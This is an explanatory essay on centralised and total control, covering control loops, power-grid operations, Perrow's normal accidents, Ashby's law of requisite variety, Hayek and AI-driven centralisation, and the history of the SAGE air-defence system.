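# Centralised Control and Total-Control Designs, from Cold War Command Systems to Frontier AI

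## What centralised and total control mean

Under centralised control, one body or machine makes the decisions that bind all parts of a system. Governments and engineers have used it, or tried to use it, for air defence, nuclear weapons, national economies and the policing of whole populations. More recently, some people have proposed it for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of a given time. Total control is a more ambitious aim, in which one controller sees everything relevant, can override every part and lets in nothing it has not approved. Real systems rarely come near that, and many systems described as centralised are centralised in only one respect.

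### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of goals, whereas in ordinary speech the word suggests one party commanding another. A person, firm or government is in control when it can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and can then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not a reliable method. The paper calls the party that sets a goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system".

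Chin and colleagues' simplest example is a thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. The thermometer takes a reading, the thermostat compares it with the permitted range and selects a response, and the heater carries it out. The next reading reflects the heater's effect and any change in the weather, and the cycle repeats. Chin and colleagues call the three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention, and trace the idea to cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Two features of the thermostat carry over to much larger systems. Its sensing is partial, since it reads the air at only one spot, and its responses depend on a model of the room, even if that model is only that heating raises the temperature. The person who sets the dial chooses the 20-degree target.

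A power-grid control room runs the same loop with far more at stake. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes each of North America's four interconnected grids as essentially one large machine. Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. It should stay at 60 cycles per second, and it rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little.

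Grid operators do their sensing at a console. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a guideline from the corporation that develops the grid's reliability standards, lists what an operator should be able to monitor, including the frequency, the status and output of generators, and the reserves available in real time. Operators decide which generators to run, usually in order of cost, and judge whether the grid could survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or line. They have to meet this test, called the N-1 criterion, at all times. Their interventions range from raising a plant's output to cutting off customers. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to normal limits and prepare it for another failure.

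Much of the grid's control happens outside that room, however. Generators have governors, devices that sense the speed of the shaft and adjust the steam driving it within a fraction of a second, before any operator could act. FERC notes that if a large generator in Kentucky fails, the frequency can dip from Miami to Toronto, and generators under automatic control across the eastern grid each raise their output a little to make up the loss. The operators adjust a grid that thousands of these faster loops are already regulating.

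Control therefore depends on the goal in question. In Chin and colleagues' formal definition, an entity controls a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has a system available that can reliably achieve it. An entity can control a goal without controlling all of its sub-goals. A delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time without controlling how a driver handles the truck, and a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. So the number of decisions made at the centre is a poor measure of how much control the centre has.

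### Four things that can sit in one place

If control has parts, so does centralisation. It helps to distinguish four: information (who sees the state of the whole system), decision (who chooses what happens next), the power to stop (who can halt the system or cut off part of it) and admission (who or what may enter).

The grid centralises some of these and disperses others. Information is fairly centralised. Reliability coordinators, the bodies with the highest operating authority, have what FERC calls a wide-area view, although there are 13 of them in the eastern grid, two in the western and one in Texas. Routine decisions are much more dispersed. About 101 balancing authorities across the United States match generation to demand within their own boundaries, and about 174 transmission operators and 1,054 generation entities run the lines and plants.

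In an electricity grid, the power to stop exists at both the top and the bottom of the control hierarchy. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2005), a standard that NERC has since revised, required coordinators to have the authority to order others to immediately change generation, reconfigure transmission or reduce load. A coordinator could delegate tasks by giving others authority in advance to act, but it kept the responsibility. Other operators carry out the cuts. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, from MRO, a regional reliability body in the Midwest, describes how regional transmission operators and the system operators of member organisations do this. At the bottom, protective relays disconnect a faulty line based on their own measurements, without anyone's approval.

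Admission is controlled even more loosely, at least on the demand side. Households turn on ovens without asking the coordinator, and generators adjust their output to match demand.

Admission has historically been the most open part of the internet. Nottingham notes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that nobody needs permission to connect to it or to deploy an application on it. He also distinguishes two advantages that a party gains when communications must pass through it. It can watch what others do (the "panopticon effect"), and it can shape or refuse what they do (the "chokepoint effect"). The first is central information, and the second is close to the power to stop. They often occur together but need not, and the combination matters when judging a design. An authority that can halt a system without seeing its condition is likely to halt it at the wrong moments,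 and one without the power to halt anything can't act on what it sees.

### Total control, closure and containment

Total control is the limit at which all four lie with a single controller. A design can approach this limit but never reach it. Chin and colleagues argue that no entity can have "absolute control", meaning certainty that it can set goals and achieve them. This differs slightly from total control, but their reasons apply to both. Success is never certain, and nobody can guarantee that a control loop has no faults. No system has a response to every possible disturbance, which is the problem behind Ashby's law of requisite variety. Any system that contains people or organisations with their own goals also gives them some power.

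A controller could try to remove this last obstacle by binding its subordinates more tightly. But according to the paper, rules that keep subordinates in line with the centre also limit what they can do when something unexpected happens. Beyond some point, tighter rules can therefore weaken the centre's control.

Designers can also move closer to total control through closure, which means shutting a system to outside people, inputs, changes or inspection so that its behaviour stays predictable. Closure is appealing because a controller acts on a model of its surroundings, and the model is only good while the surroundings resemble it. Designers can either improve the model or keep out whatever it does not cover.

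The computers that control the power grid show why keeping a system closed is appealing but difficult. According to FERC, utilities ran their control systems for many years with no links to outside computers. This isolation protected the systems, more or less as a by-product, until utilities gradually connected them to their office networks and the internet. Those connections gave attackers a way in and meant that a single attack could affect several companies at once. FERC now points to layered defences, which assume that an intruder may get past the first barrier.

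Shutting out strangers also differs from shutting out inspectors. Both make a system more predictable to the people who run it, but an outside inspector may find a mistake that the controller has missed. A design that shuts out inspectors loses this means of correction, and its controller may not notice the loss.

Containment means keeping a dangerous capability, or its effects, inside a boundary. It is easily confused with closure, which mostly concerns what gets in. A laboratory can contain a pathogen while admitting inspectors, and a government can close an archive that holds nothing dangerous. Containment also does not need a central controller. On a power grid, engineers set relays to disconnect the smallest possible section around a fault, with backup relays that disconnect a larger section if the first ones fail. Each relay works from local readings, and together they can keep a fallen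 tree in one county from causing a regional blackout.

### One computer or one office

People also use "centralised" for two conditions with different causes. In engineering centralisation, one machine or component makes the decision for the rest, while in political centralisation one office or firm does. Nottingham makes a similar distinction, though he uses "political" only for control by a country and treats the power of firms separately.

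A large cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet, meets the political condition but not the engineering one. It runs redundant machines so that a failed server or a cut cable does not stop the service. But one company runs them all, with the same code, a limited choice of hardware, the same administrative habits and a unified control plane, the layer of software that configures everything else. Nottingham points out that any of these shared elements could cause a widespread failure despite the spare machines. The two conditions are therefore not fully separate, because a single owner tends to use common components. He adds that customers can choose other providers, which makes the ease of switching important.

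The Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is close to the opposite case. It needs one authoritative list at the top because a name has to mean the same thing everywhere, and engineering can't remove that central element. But no single government or firm controls the list. ICANN, the organisation that manages it, gives many stakeholders a part in its governance. Nottingham still counts such an organisation as a centralising entity, with its governance as a check on the risk, and he reports that some critics reject ICANN's oversight as illegitimate.

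The two conditions call for different remedies. Spare machines protect against the failure of a component but not against an owner who misuses the service. A board with many members may restrain the owner, but it will not keep the service running if the only copy of a database is lost.

### When one party's gain is not another's loss

Chin and colleagues write that control "is not always a zero-sum game". One party can gain control at another's expense, and they give the example of a government that uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say. But they stress that several parties can also lose control together, as could happen in the market for AI services. They cite a 2025 figure that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A failure at one of them could disable many customers at once, and nobody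 would gain the control that those customers lost.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 fits this description well. It began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England. Operators on both sides of the border lost control of the same goal, and no rival took control of it.

The reverse can also happen, though this goes beyond the paper's own examples. Utilities connected their grids partly because sharing generation helps each of them cope with the loss of a plant. A utility that accepts a coordinator's right to order cuts gives up some freedom but may be better able to keep its customers supplied than it was alone. Determining whether a given centre has taken control from others or added to what everyone has therefore requires evidence on Chin and colleagues' two questions, who is in control and at what level, from before and after the change.

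Four further questions help describe any system that someone has placed, or proposes to place, under a single controller. What pushed it toward one controller, and was the pressure technical or political? What did the designers close off, and to whom? What did they gain, relative to their goal? What failed, or continued outside the controller's reach?

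## Why complex systems attract a single controller

Several pressures tend to move decisions toward one person, office or machine. Some failures happen too fast for consultation, and some systems are so interconnected that a fix in one place causes harm in another. Politicians and the public want someone to hold responsible. Accidents also tend to lead to new rules, which someone has to write and enforce. These pressures often act together, though they do not all lead to the same kind of centre.

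### Speed, interdependence and blame

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, sorts failures by how much time they leave the operator. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a person can shut it down. In a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear power reactor, a failure can develop within seconds and without warning. Bainbridge concluded that such failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

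Decisions that must be made too quickly for consultation can still be made locally, as the power grid's protective relays show. The case for a central controller is stronger when the parts of a system also depend on each other. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. An operator who cools the first process to protect it may unknowingly disrupt the second. An aircraft carrier's deck is similar, because the position of each aircraft limits where the others can go. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, report that one of them tried parking aircraft on the crew's scale model and jammed the deck completely. On the real ship, the crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side to clear the jam.

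Political pressure for central control concerns who answers for a failure more than who can prevent one. After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which replaced the industry's voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones that one certified body writes and one federal regulator approves. The Act centralised the rules and their enforcement, but the utilities kept their plants and lines, and most operating decisions stayed where they were. Bainbridge noted that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. An organisation may therefore keep a person nominally in charge after machines have taken over most of the decisions. Perrow adds another explanation, that designers and managers like to centralise power. He found fairly consistently that risky systems erred towards centralisation.

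Accidents then add restrictions. Rochlin and colleagues call the US Navy's written guidelines for flight operations "the book of historical errors". The guidelines forbid actions that once ended badly and give little help with doing the job well. Forbidding such actions is reasonable, but investigators may choose the wrong things to forbid. Perrow points out that when they find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without examining the plants that had both conditions and no accident. He cites Scott Snook's study of two US fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather. One sortie in more than 1,000 had gone wrong, and the hundreds of remedial steps that followed were, in Perrow's summary, largely irrelevant.

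New safeguards can also make a system harder to understand. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that added warnings and safety devices increase complexity and may create new kinds of accident. An organisation that adds a safeguard after every accident may therefore cause another unexpected one, which becomes a further argument for tighter control.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge described a similar cycle in the control room. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hardest ones. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

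Taking over manual control gets harder as the automation gets better. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than a beginner. Operators also need an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and the plant is probably already behaving abnormally.

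The limits of human monitoring give designers reasons to automate more. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge thought that operators might even need "alarms on alarms". An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can, so designers need more automation to look for unusual movements. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more factors, nobody can check its decisions in real time.

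People who use an automated aid tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. Bainbridge did not use the term, but she observed that operators stop monitoring effectively when a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

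Some of the research she cited points the other way. In one study, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, operators left most of the assignments to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. So people may trust a machine too little as well as too much, and their workload seems to matter.

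Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using simulators if that was impossible. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act. Organisations that automate to save labour have a reason to resist this advice. By automating, they also move decisions from the people at the equipment to the people who design the control system, and Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble.

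### Perrow's dilemma and Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory classifies systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so fast or so rigidly that there is no slack to correct an error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

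Tight coupling and complexity require opposite arrangements of authority. In a tightly coupled system, events move quickly and only the people at the top have a complete view, so they should make the decisions. In a complex system, only the operators near the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults, so they need discretion. Some systems are both tightly coupled and complex, and Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to centralise and decentralise one system at the same time.

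| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport: central authority | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: both at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices: either can work | Universities, research firms: local discretion |

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened to let out pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator in the control room appeared to show that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before and the fourth involved a newly installed safety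 device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the failures on its own.

Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. Steam pockets in the cooling system made the reactor appear to have plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency water injection, as they had been trained to do. This made the accident worse. The designers had not considered that steam could make the readings misleading. Over half of the core melted, and Perrow writes that all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not recognised what was wrong.

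The accident illustrates both sides of the dilemma. Standard training is a form of central control because its designers make decisions for operators in advance, and at Three Mile Island those decisions did not fit the situation. But it is unclear whether more discretion would have saved the core. The original operators had the same instruments as the newcomer and did not solve the problem, and the newcomer may have helped mainly by bringing a fresh view. Perrow himself accepted that immediate, centralised responses to failures had advantages.

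He saw no clear solution beyond a major redesign that would make such plants simpler and less tightly coupled, but also somewhat less efficient. He reports that Canada's CANDU reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than the American ones but far less efficient. US power companies had adopted a naval design and enlarged it to gain economies of scale. On this account, the need for central control came partly from earlier choices about cost.

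Perrow's theory does not cover most accidents, which are component failures that someone could have prevented. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each case. The dilemma is therefore best read as applying to a small class of systems. Perrow wrote in an essay for The Montreal Review, also titled *Normal Accidents*, that society had needed vast decentralisation and that the opposite had been occurring.

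### Organisations in which authority moves

Rochlin and colleagues studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity utility and US aircraft carriers, which seemed to manage what Perrow thought so difficult. All three did dangerous, complex work with very few serious failures, and researchers came to call them high-reliability organisations.

An aircraft carrier is formally a steep military hierarchy, but flight operations work differently because events on the deck can happen too quickly for an appeal up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations without asking first. Superiors may review the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flights through continual argument among many units, and a senior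 officer settles the matter by direct order only when they reach an impasse. One officer described the ship as having several overlaid forms of organisation, with the task determining which applied.

The crew also constantly checks its own work. Before each landing, teams set four separate engines for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening as they report the settings. When the researchers visited the carrier *Enterprise* in April 1987, it had reached its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million settings, and had no recorded loss of an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Across the whole fleet, experienced crew members estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred in 20 years.

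This is good evidence that a tightly coupled, dangerous operation can combine hierarchy with local discretion. But the sailor's discretion is largely a power to stop, which is most useful where stopping is fairly safe. Bainbridge pointed out that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. The arrangement also depends on trained people who share an understanding of the work. The Navy maintains that understanding through constant retraining, even though almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

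Air traffic control achieves reliability differently. Rochlin and colleagues note that civil controllers stay well away from the limits of safe operation, with fixed rules such as a five-mile gap between aircraft. Perrow similarly attributes the safety of air traffic to separation rules and narrow routes, which loosened the coupling. So this case supports his advice to add slack as much as it supports the idea that people can handle tightly coupled systems.

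*Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same research tradition, cautions that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the organisations around them. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF 2003) describes how a reliable crew on the submarine *Greeneville* became unreliable within hours, when a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. Scott Sagan tested the two theories on accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces and, as Perrow reports, found the high-reliability view inadequate.

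### How many responses a controller needs

The carrier studies suggest that one person can't usefully make every decision, and a law from cybernetics quantifies the difficulty. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats regulation as a game in which a disturbance arrives, the regulator chooses a response, and together they determine the outcome. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only if its own responses have enough variety.

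Suppose that a system faces 12 distinct disturbances and its controller has 3 responses. A table of the outcomes has a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Suppose also that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so no outcome appears twice in a column. The controller picks one cell in each row to produce as few different outcomes as possible. With only three columns, it can produce any one outcome in at most three rows, so covering all 12 rows takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. To hold the system to a single outcome, the controller would need 12 responses.

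Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, or logarithms to base 2, the example gives about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, and 2 bits correspond to four outcomes.

The result is a lower bound on the number of outcomes. A controller may do worse if the table is unfavourable, if it can't tell which disturbance has arrived, or if it chooses badly. The law doesn't address whether the outcomes are acceptable. If all four remaining outcomes are acceptable, as when a thermostat allows a range of temperatures, the regulation has succeeded.

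The bound is lower if the surroundings absorb some disturbances on their own. Ashby accounted for this by letting each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which reduces the minimum by a further log k. If k is 2 in the example, the minimum falls from four outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, describes how a bacterium usually finds food and avoids poison in a varied environment, even though it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. Counting disturbances alone can therefore exaggerate how much a controller has to do.

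The limit applies to a central controller's communication as well as its responses, because a regulator can't cancel more variety than its channels can carry. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each capable of a million bits of variety in its manoeuvres per day. Ten signallers each send him 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours, a total of 576,000 bits when he would need 10 million. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so he has to leave most decisions to other people.

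Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators. By the law of requisite variety, Hitler's own power to regulate Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power", though people commonly called his control total. Ashby meant this as an exact claim, to be tested in the future. Any further control came from subordinates, who chose at least some of their own responses. A controller can recruit more subordinates or give them more freedom, an approach that the management theorist Stafford Beer later built on. A controller can also reduce disturbances by closing the system to whatever it cannot handle, which helps explain the appeal of what the historian Paul Edwards called the "closed world" of Cold War computing.

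### Knowledge that the centre does not have

Even a controller with enough responses has to know which one to use. The Navy ran into this problem when it tried to introduce ZOG, a computer system, on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. ZOG could work as planned only if someone entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any one person in the Navy had such knowledge, and judged the task nearly impossible without a special effort to collect it.

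The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument about whole economies in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that nobody knows everyone's preferences, every available resource and every method of production. If one planner did, finding the best plan would be a problem of calculation. Much of this information is what Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. It changes constantly, and much of its value is lost when it is combined into statistics. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision.

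A local decision-maker still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices supply this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce. Prices coordinate people in this way without a central planner, but only for effects that someone has to pay for. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker for systems such as power grids, where one operator's mistake can black out its neighbours before any price changes.

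Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's case for decentralised decisions. It could record local knowledge that people previously could not write down or hand over, and it could increase the centre's capacity to interpret and act on that knowledge. Their slides for a September 2025 workshop, which list Hitzig's affiliation as OpenAI, start from the principle that knowledge and decisions belong in the same place. An aircraft carrier's crew does this by letting whoever has the knowledge decide, but AI might make it easier to move the knowledge to a central decision-maker instead.

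Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model comes from the economics of property rights. Contracts can't cover every situation, so it matters who owns an asset and can decide about it when something unforeseen happens. A chain of cafés, for example, has good reason to let a local manager decide as long as only the manager knows what the customers want. If AI turns that knowledge into something headquarters can own, the manager loses this advantage. Headquarters gains even more if data from many cafés is worth more when pooled. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence "largely consistent" with this. They also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

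In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that this could happen but thinks the opposite is also possible. He observes that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes knowledge transferable, the café owner may acquire the skills of headquarters and no longer need it. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. He also argues that AI is likely to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, although this depends on competition and regulation. He doubts that conclusions about planned economies follow from a model of firms.

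Goldfarb's first point seems the most important, because it uses the model's own mechanism to reach the opposite result. Whether AI favours the centre then depends on whose knowledge was harder to transfer, and on who owns the systems that record it. Recording local knowledge also does not fully answer Hayek, who was concerned with circumstances that keep changing. A company can learn everything a manager knew last year and still need someone to notice what changed this morning. AI with access to enough sensors might notice such changes too, but the centre would then depend on those sensors being in the right places.

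### "Requires" and "is compatible with"

None of these arguments settles how much central authority a technology requires. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner separated a strong claim, that a technology requires a particular political arrangement to work, from a weaker one, that it is strongly compatible with such an arrangement. Advocates of solar power, for example, often claimed only that it suits a decentralised and democratic society. Winner also asked whether a required arrangement must hold only inside the technical system or also in the society around it.

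Friedrich Engels had argued a century earlier that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea all needed firm authority, whatever the politics of the country. The aircraft carrier is a useful test of his claim because it is a ship with far greater dangers than any Engels knew. It has a captain and a strict hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues believed that formal rank made the informal cooperation possible. But even the most junior sailors can halt flight operations. So a carrier may need a hierarchy without needing every important decision to come from the top. Roberts thought similar rules would also help on the navigation bridge, where the Navy kept to more formal and traditional ones.

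Showing that a technology requires central control means showing that other arrangements fail because of the technology itself, and not because of a design chosen for efficiency. It is not enough that its owners have always run it centrally. By that standard, an interconnected grid requires some coordination between its operators but not a single owner. Three Mile Island shows that one reactor design was hard to govern, and Perrow's comparison with the Canadian reactors suggests that other designs might have been easier.

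Winner's strongest example was the atomic bomb. He argued that its destructive power demands a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to influences that might make it unpredictable, even in a democracy. The argument is more convincing for the bomb than for a mill or a railway because nobody can correct a mistaken detonation, so nobody should be able to use the bomb without authority. But this doesn't determine how many people must agree to its use, and putting one person at the top of the chain of command is only one option.

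## SAGE, the computerised air defence of North America

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a network of radars and computers that the US Air Force built to defend North America against Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. It ran from 1958 to 1983. Its computers were among the first to work in real time, processing information fast enough to guide events as they happened. SAGE also gave the armed forces a model for putting a computer at the centre of command.

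### Soviet bombers and scattered radars

In September 1949, air filters on a US weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris off the Soviet coast from the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre that later designed SAGE, says that only an atomic explosion could explain the readings. The Korean War began the following June, and by the end of 1950 the US government had authorised a network of 75 radar stations, according to the Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE*.

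More radars were of little use unless someone could combine their reports in time. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual for SAGE's computers, explains that the earlier system depended on human operators at every stage and that aircraft had become too fast for it. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* also lists poor radar coverage at low altitude among the earlier system's problems. The Air Force needed many small "gap-filler" radars to fix this, which meant more reports to combine.

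The Air Force also asked the public to help. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a lecture transcript on SAGE from the Computer Museum History Center, the historian Paul Edwards describes the Ground Observer Corps, which at its peak had 305,000 volunteers watching the sky from 8,000 posts. They telephoned the nearest air base when they saw something suspicious, often an airliner or a bird. By the time the base had checked a report, a real bomber would already have arrived. Commanders ignored the reports, and Edwards thinks the programme's real purpose was public relations.

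A useful defence also had to be almost perfect. Edwards notes that the best result on record was from the Battle of Britain, when the defenders shot down about 10% of the attacking aircraft. That was enough to win against conventional bombs, but half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would have been a catastrophe. According to *AN/FSQ-7*, a history of SAGE's computer, the SAGE engineer Robert Everett wanted a system that could maintain "a complete, up-to-date picture" of the situation over wide areas of the country.

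### One track from radar to interceptor

SAGE divided the continent into sectors and gave each a direction centre, a windowless concrete building with a pair of large computers. An Air Force film shown at the Computer Museum History Center lecture follows one group of hostile aircraft, track A-137, through the system.

Long-range radars detected aircraft, and the radar stations sent the aircraft's positions over telephone lines to a direction centre. The computer there calculated their tracks and displayed them on the operators' screens. James Wong, who worked on the control program, recalled that his colleagues designed it around a radar sweep of 15 seconds. The program divided each sweep into three five-second periods and ran a different set of tasks in each.

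Operators in the air surveillance section see that the track is unidentified and pass it to the identification section. IBM describes three ways to identify an aircraft. The aircraft could carry equipment that automatically answered a radio signal. It could enter the coastal zone through an approved corridor, giving prearranged check words and flying a prearranged manoeuvre. Or it could match a flight plan, which every military and commercial flight had to file. The computer continuously compared flight plans with radar returns and counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course.

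A-137 fails these tests, and an alarm sounds in the weapons section. The senior officers judge the threat and assign the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and passes the interception to an intercept director. The computer calculates a course, which reaches the fighters either over a data link that shows instructions in the cockpit or by radio from an officer. The pilots find the bombers at 28,000 feet and fire their rockets, and the computer guides the fighters home.

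The film shows everything working. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on weapons guidance, told the same audience that early versions of the guidance program did not allow for the room a fighter needs to turn. He also recalled that one contractor built the data link's transmitters and another built its receivers. They had agreed how many bits each message would contain but not which end of a number to send first, so one of them had to redesign its equipment.

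SAGE controlled admission far more strictly than a power grid does. A pilot who approached the coast without a flight plan or a password became a suspect. Decisions were less centralised, as each direction centre fought the battle in its own sector and passed information to its neighbours. A combat centre above it watched several sectors, allocated weapons among them and reported to a higher headquarters. If both computers at a site failed, neighbouring sites could extend their coverage.

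People also made the decision to fire. Earnest said that a launch always required people at two levels, a weapons director to designate the target and an intercept director to send a missile or a fighter. Edwards added that the designers had considered launching without human involvement.

Headquarters controlled the software more tightly. Programmers at a site could write and run an urgent fix, but they could not alter the master tape. They sent the change to headquarters, which combined it with others and issued a new version, typically many months after the last. This arrangement kept the sites compatible but slowed corrections.

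### Centres, computers and cost

The Air Force scaled back its plans for SAGE while it was building the system. Volmar (2019) traces the changes through official records in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a Harvard dissertation on the history of air defence. In December 1955, the Air Force planned to build 46 direction centres by 1961. It reduced the plan to 32 direction centres and 8 combat centres in 1956, and to 28 and 8 in 1957. It eventually built 22 direction centres, three of which had a combat centre attached.

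The first SAGE centre opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey in 1958, and the last opened at North Bay, Ontario, in 1963. By then the Air Force had already closed five others, none of them more than four years old. Six were left in 1972, and the last of those closed in 1983.

Other sources give different counts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE both give 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, and the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* gives 23 sites. Volmar's figure is probably the most reliable because he accounts for individual buildings, including a combat centre in North Dakota that never received any equipment. Some of the other counts may include centres that the Air Force started but did not finish.

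IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, according to Edwards. Each direction centre had two, one active and one on standby. Together they contained more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 250 tons and used three megawatts of power. Tubes burned out often, so many people doubted that such a machine could run for long. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE Intercept Technician Console* puts its availability above 99.97%, which allows less than three hours of downtime a year. Wong had heard a figure of 98% for the system, which was still remarkable when other computers were out of order for weeks.

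The cost is harder to establish. The plan of December 1955 gave a figure of $1.161 billion, apparently for construction. By 1962, SAGE was costing $2 billion a year, and Volmar gives an estimated total of $11 billion. Edwards gives a range of $4 billion to $12 billion in dollars of about 1960. The wide range suggests that the estimates include different things, since radars, communications and running costs could all count as part of SAGE. Even the lowest estimate is more than three times the planned figure, although fewer than half the planned centres were built.

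### Edwards's closed world

Edwards (1996), in *The Closed World*, argues that SAGE was part of a way of seeing politics as well as part of a weapons programme. He took his title from literary criticism, as Edwards (1995) explains in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*. A closed-world play takes place in one bounded setting, such as a castle or a walled city, and its plot is typically a siege. After 1945, he argues, American leaders came to see the whole globe as an enclosed stage, managed by the United States, on which capitalism and communism fought.

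President Truman announced containment, the policy of stopping the spread of communism, in 1947. Edwards calls it the central metaphor. The metaphor was ambiguous. Dean Acheson, one of the policy's architects, compared communism to rotten apples that could infect the rest of the barrel. In this comparison, the United States could be either the person removing the bad apple or another apple in the barrel. Edwards sees the same ambiguity in American politics, which treated communism as both an enemy abroad and an infection at home.

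Computers supported this outlook by making large-scale, real-time central control practical and by encouraging people to see world politics as a system they could manage with the right technology. SAGE is an example of both. It drew a boundary around the continent, tried to track everything inside or approaching it, and treated anything unidentified as a possible attack. Edwards argues that SAGE could succeed as ideology even if it failed as a defence, because it made people feel less helpless.

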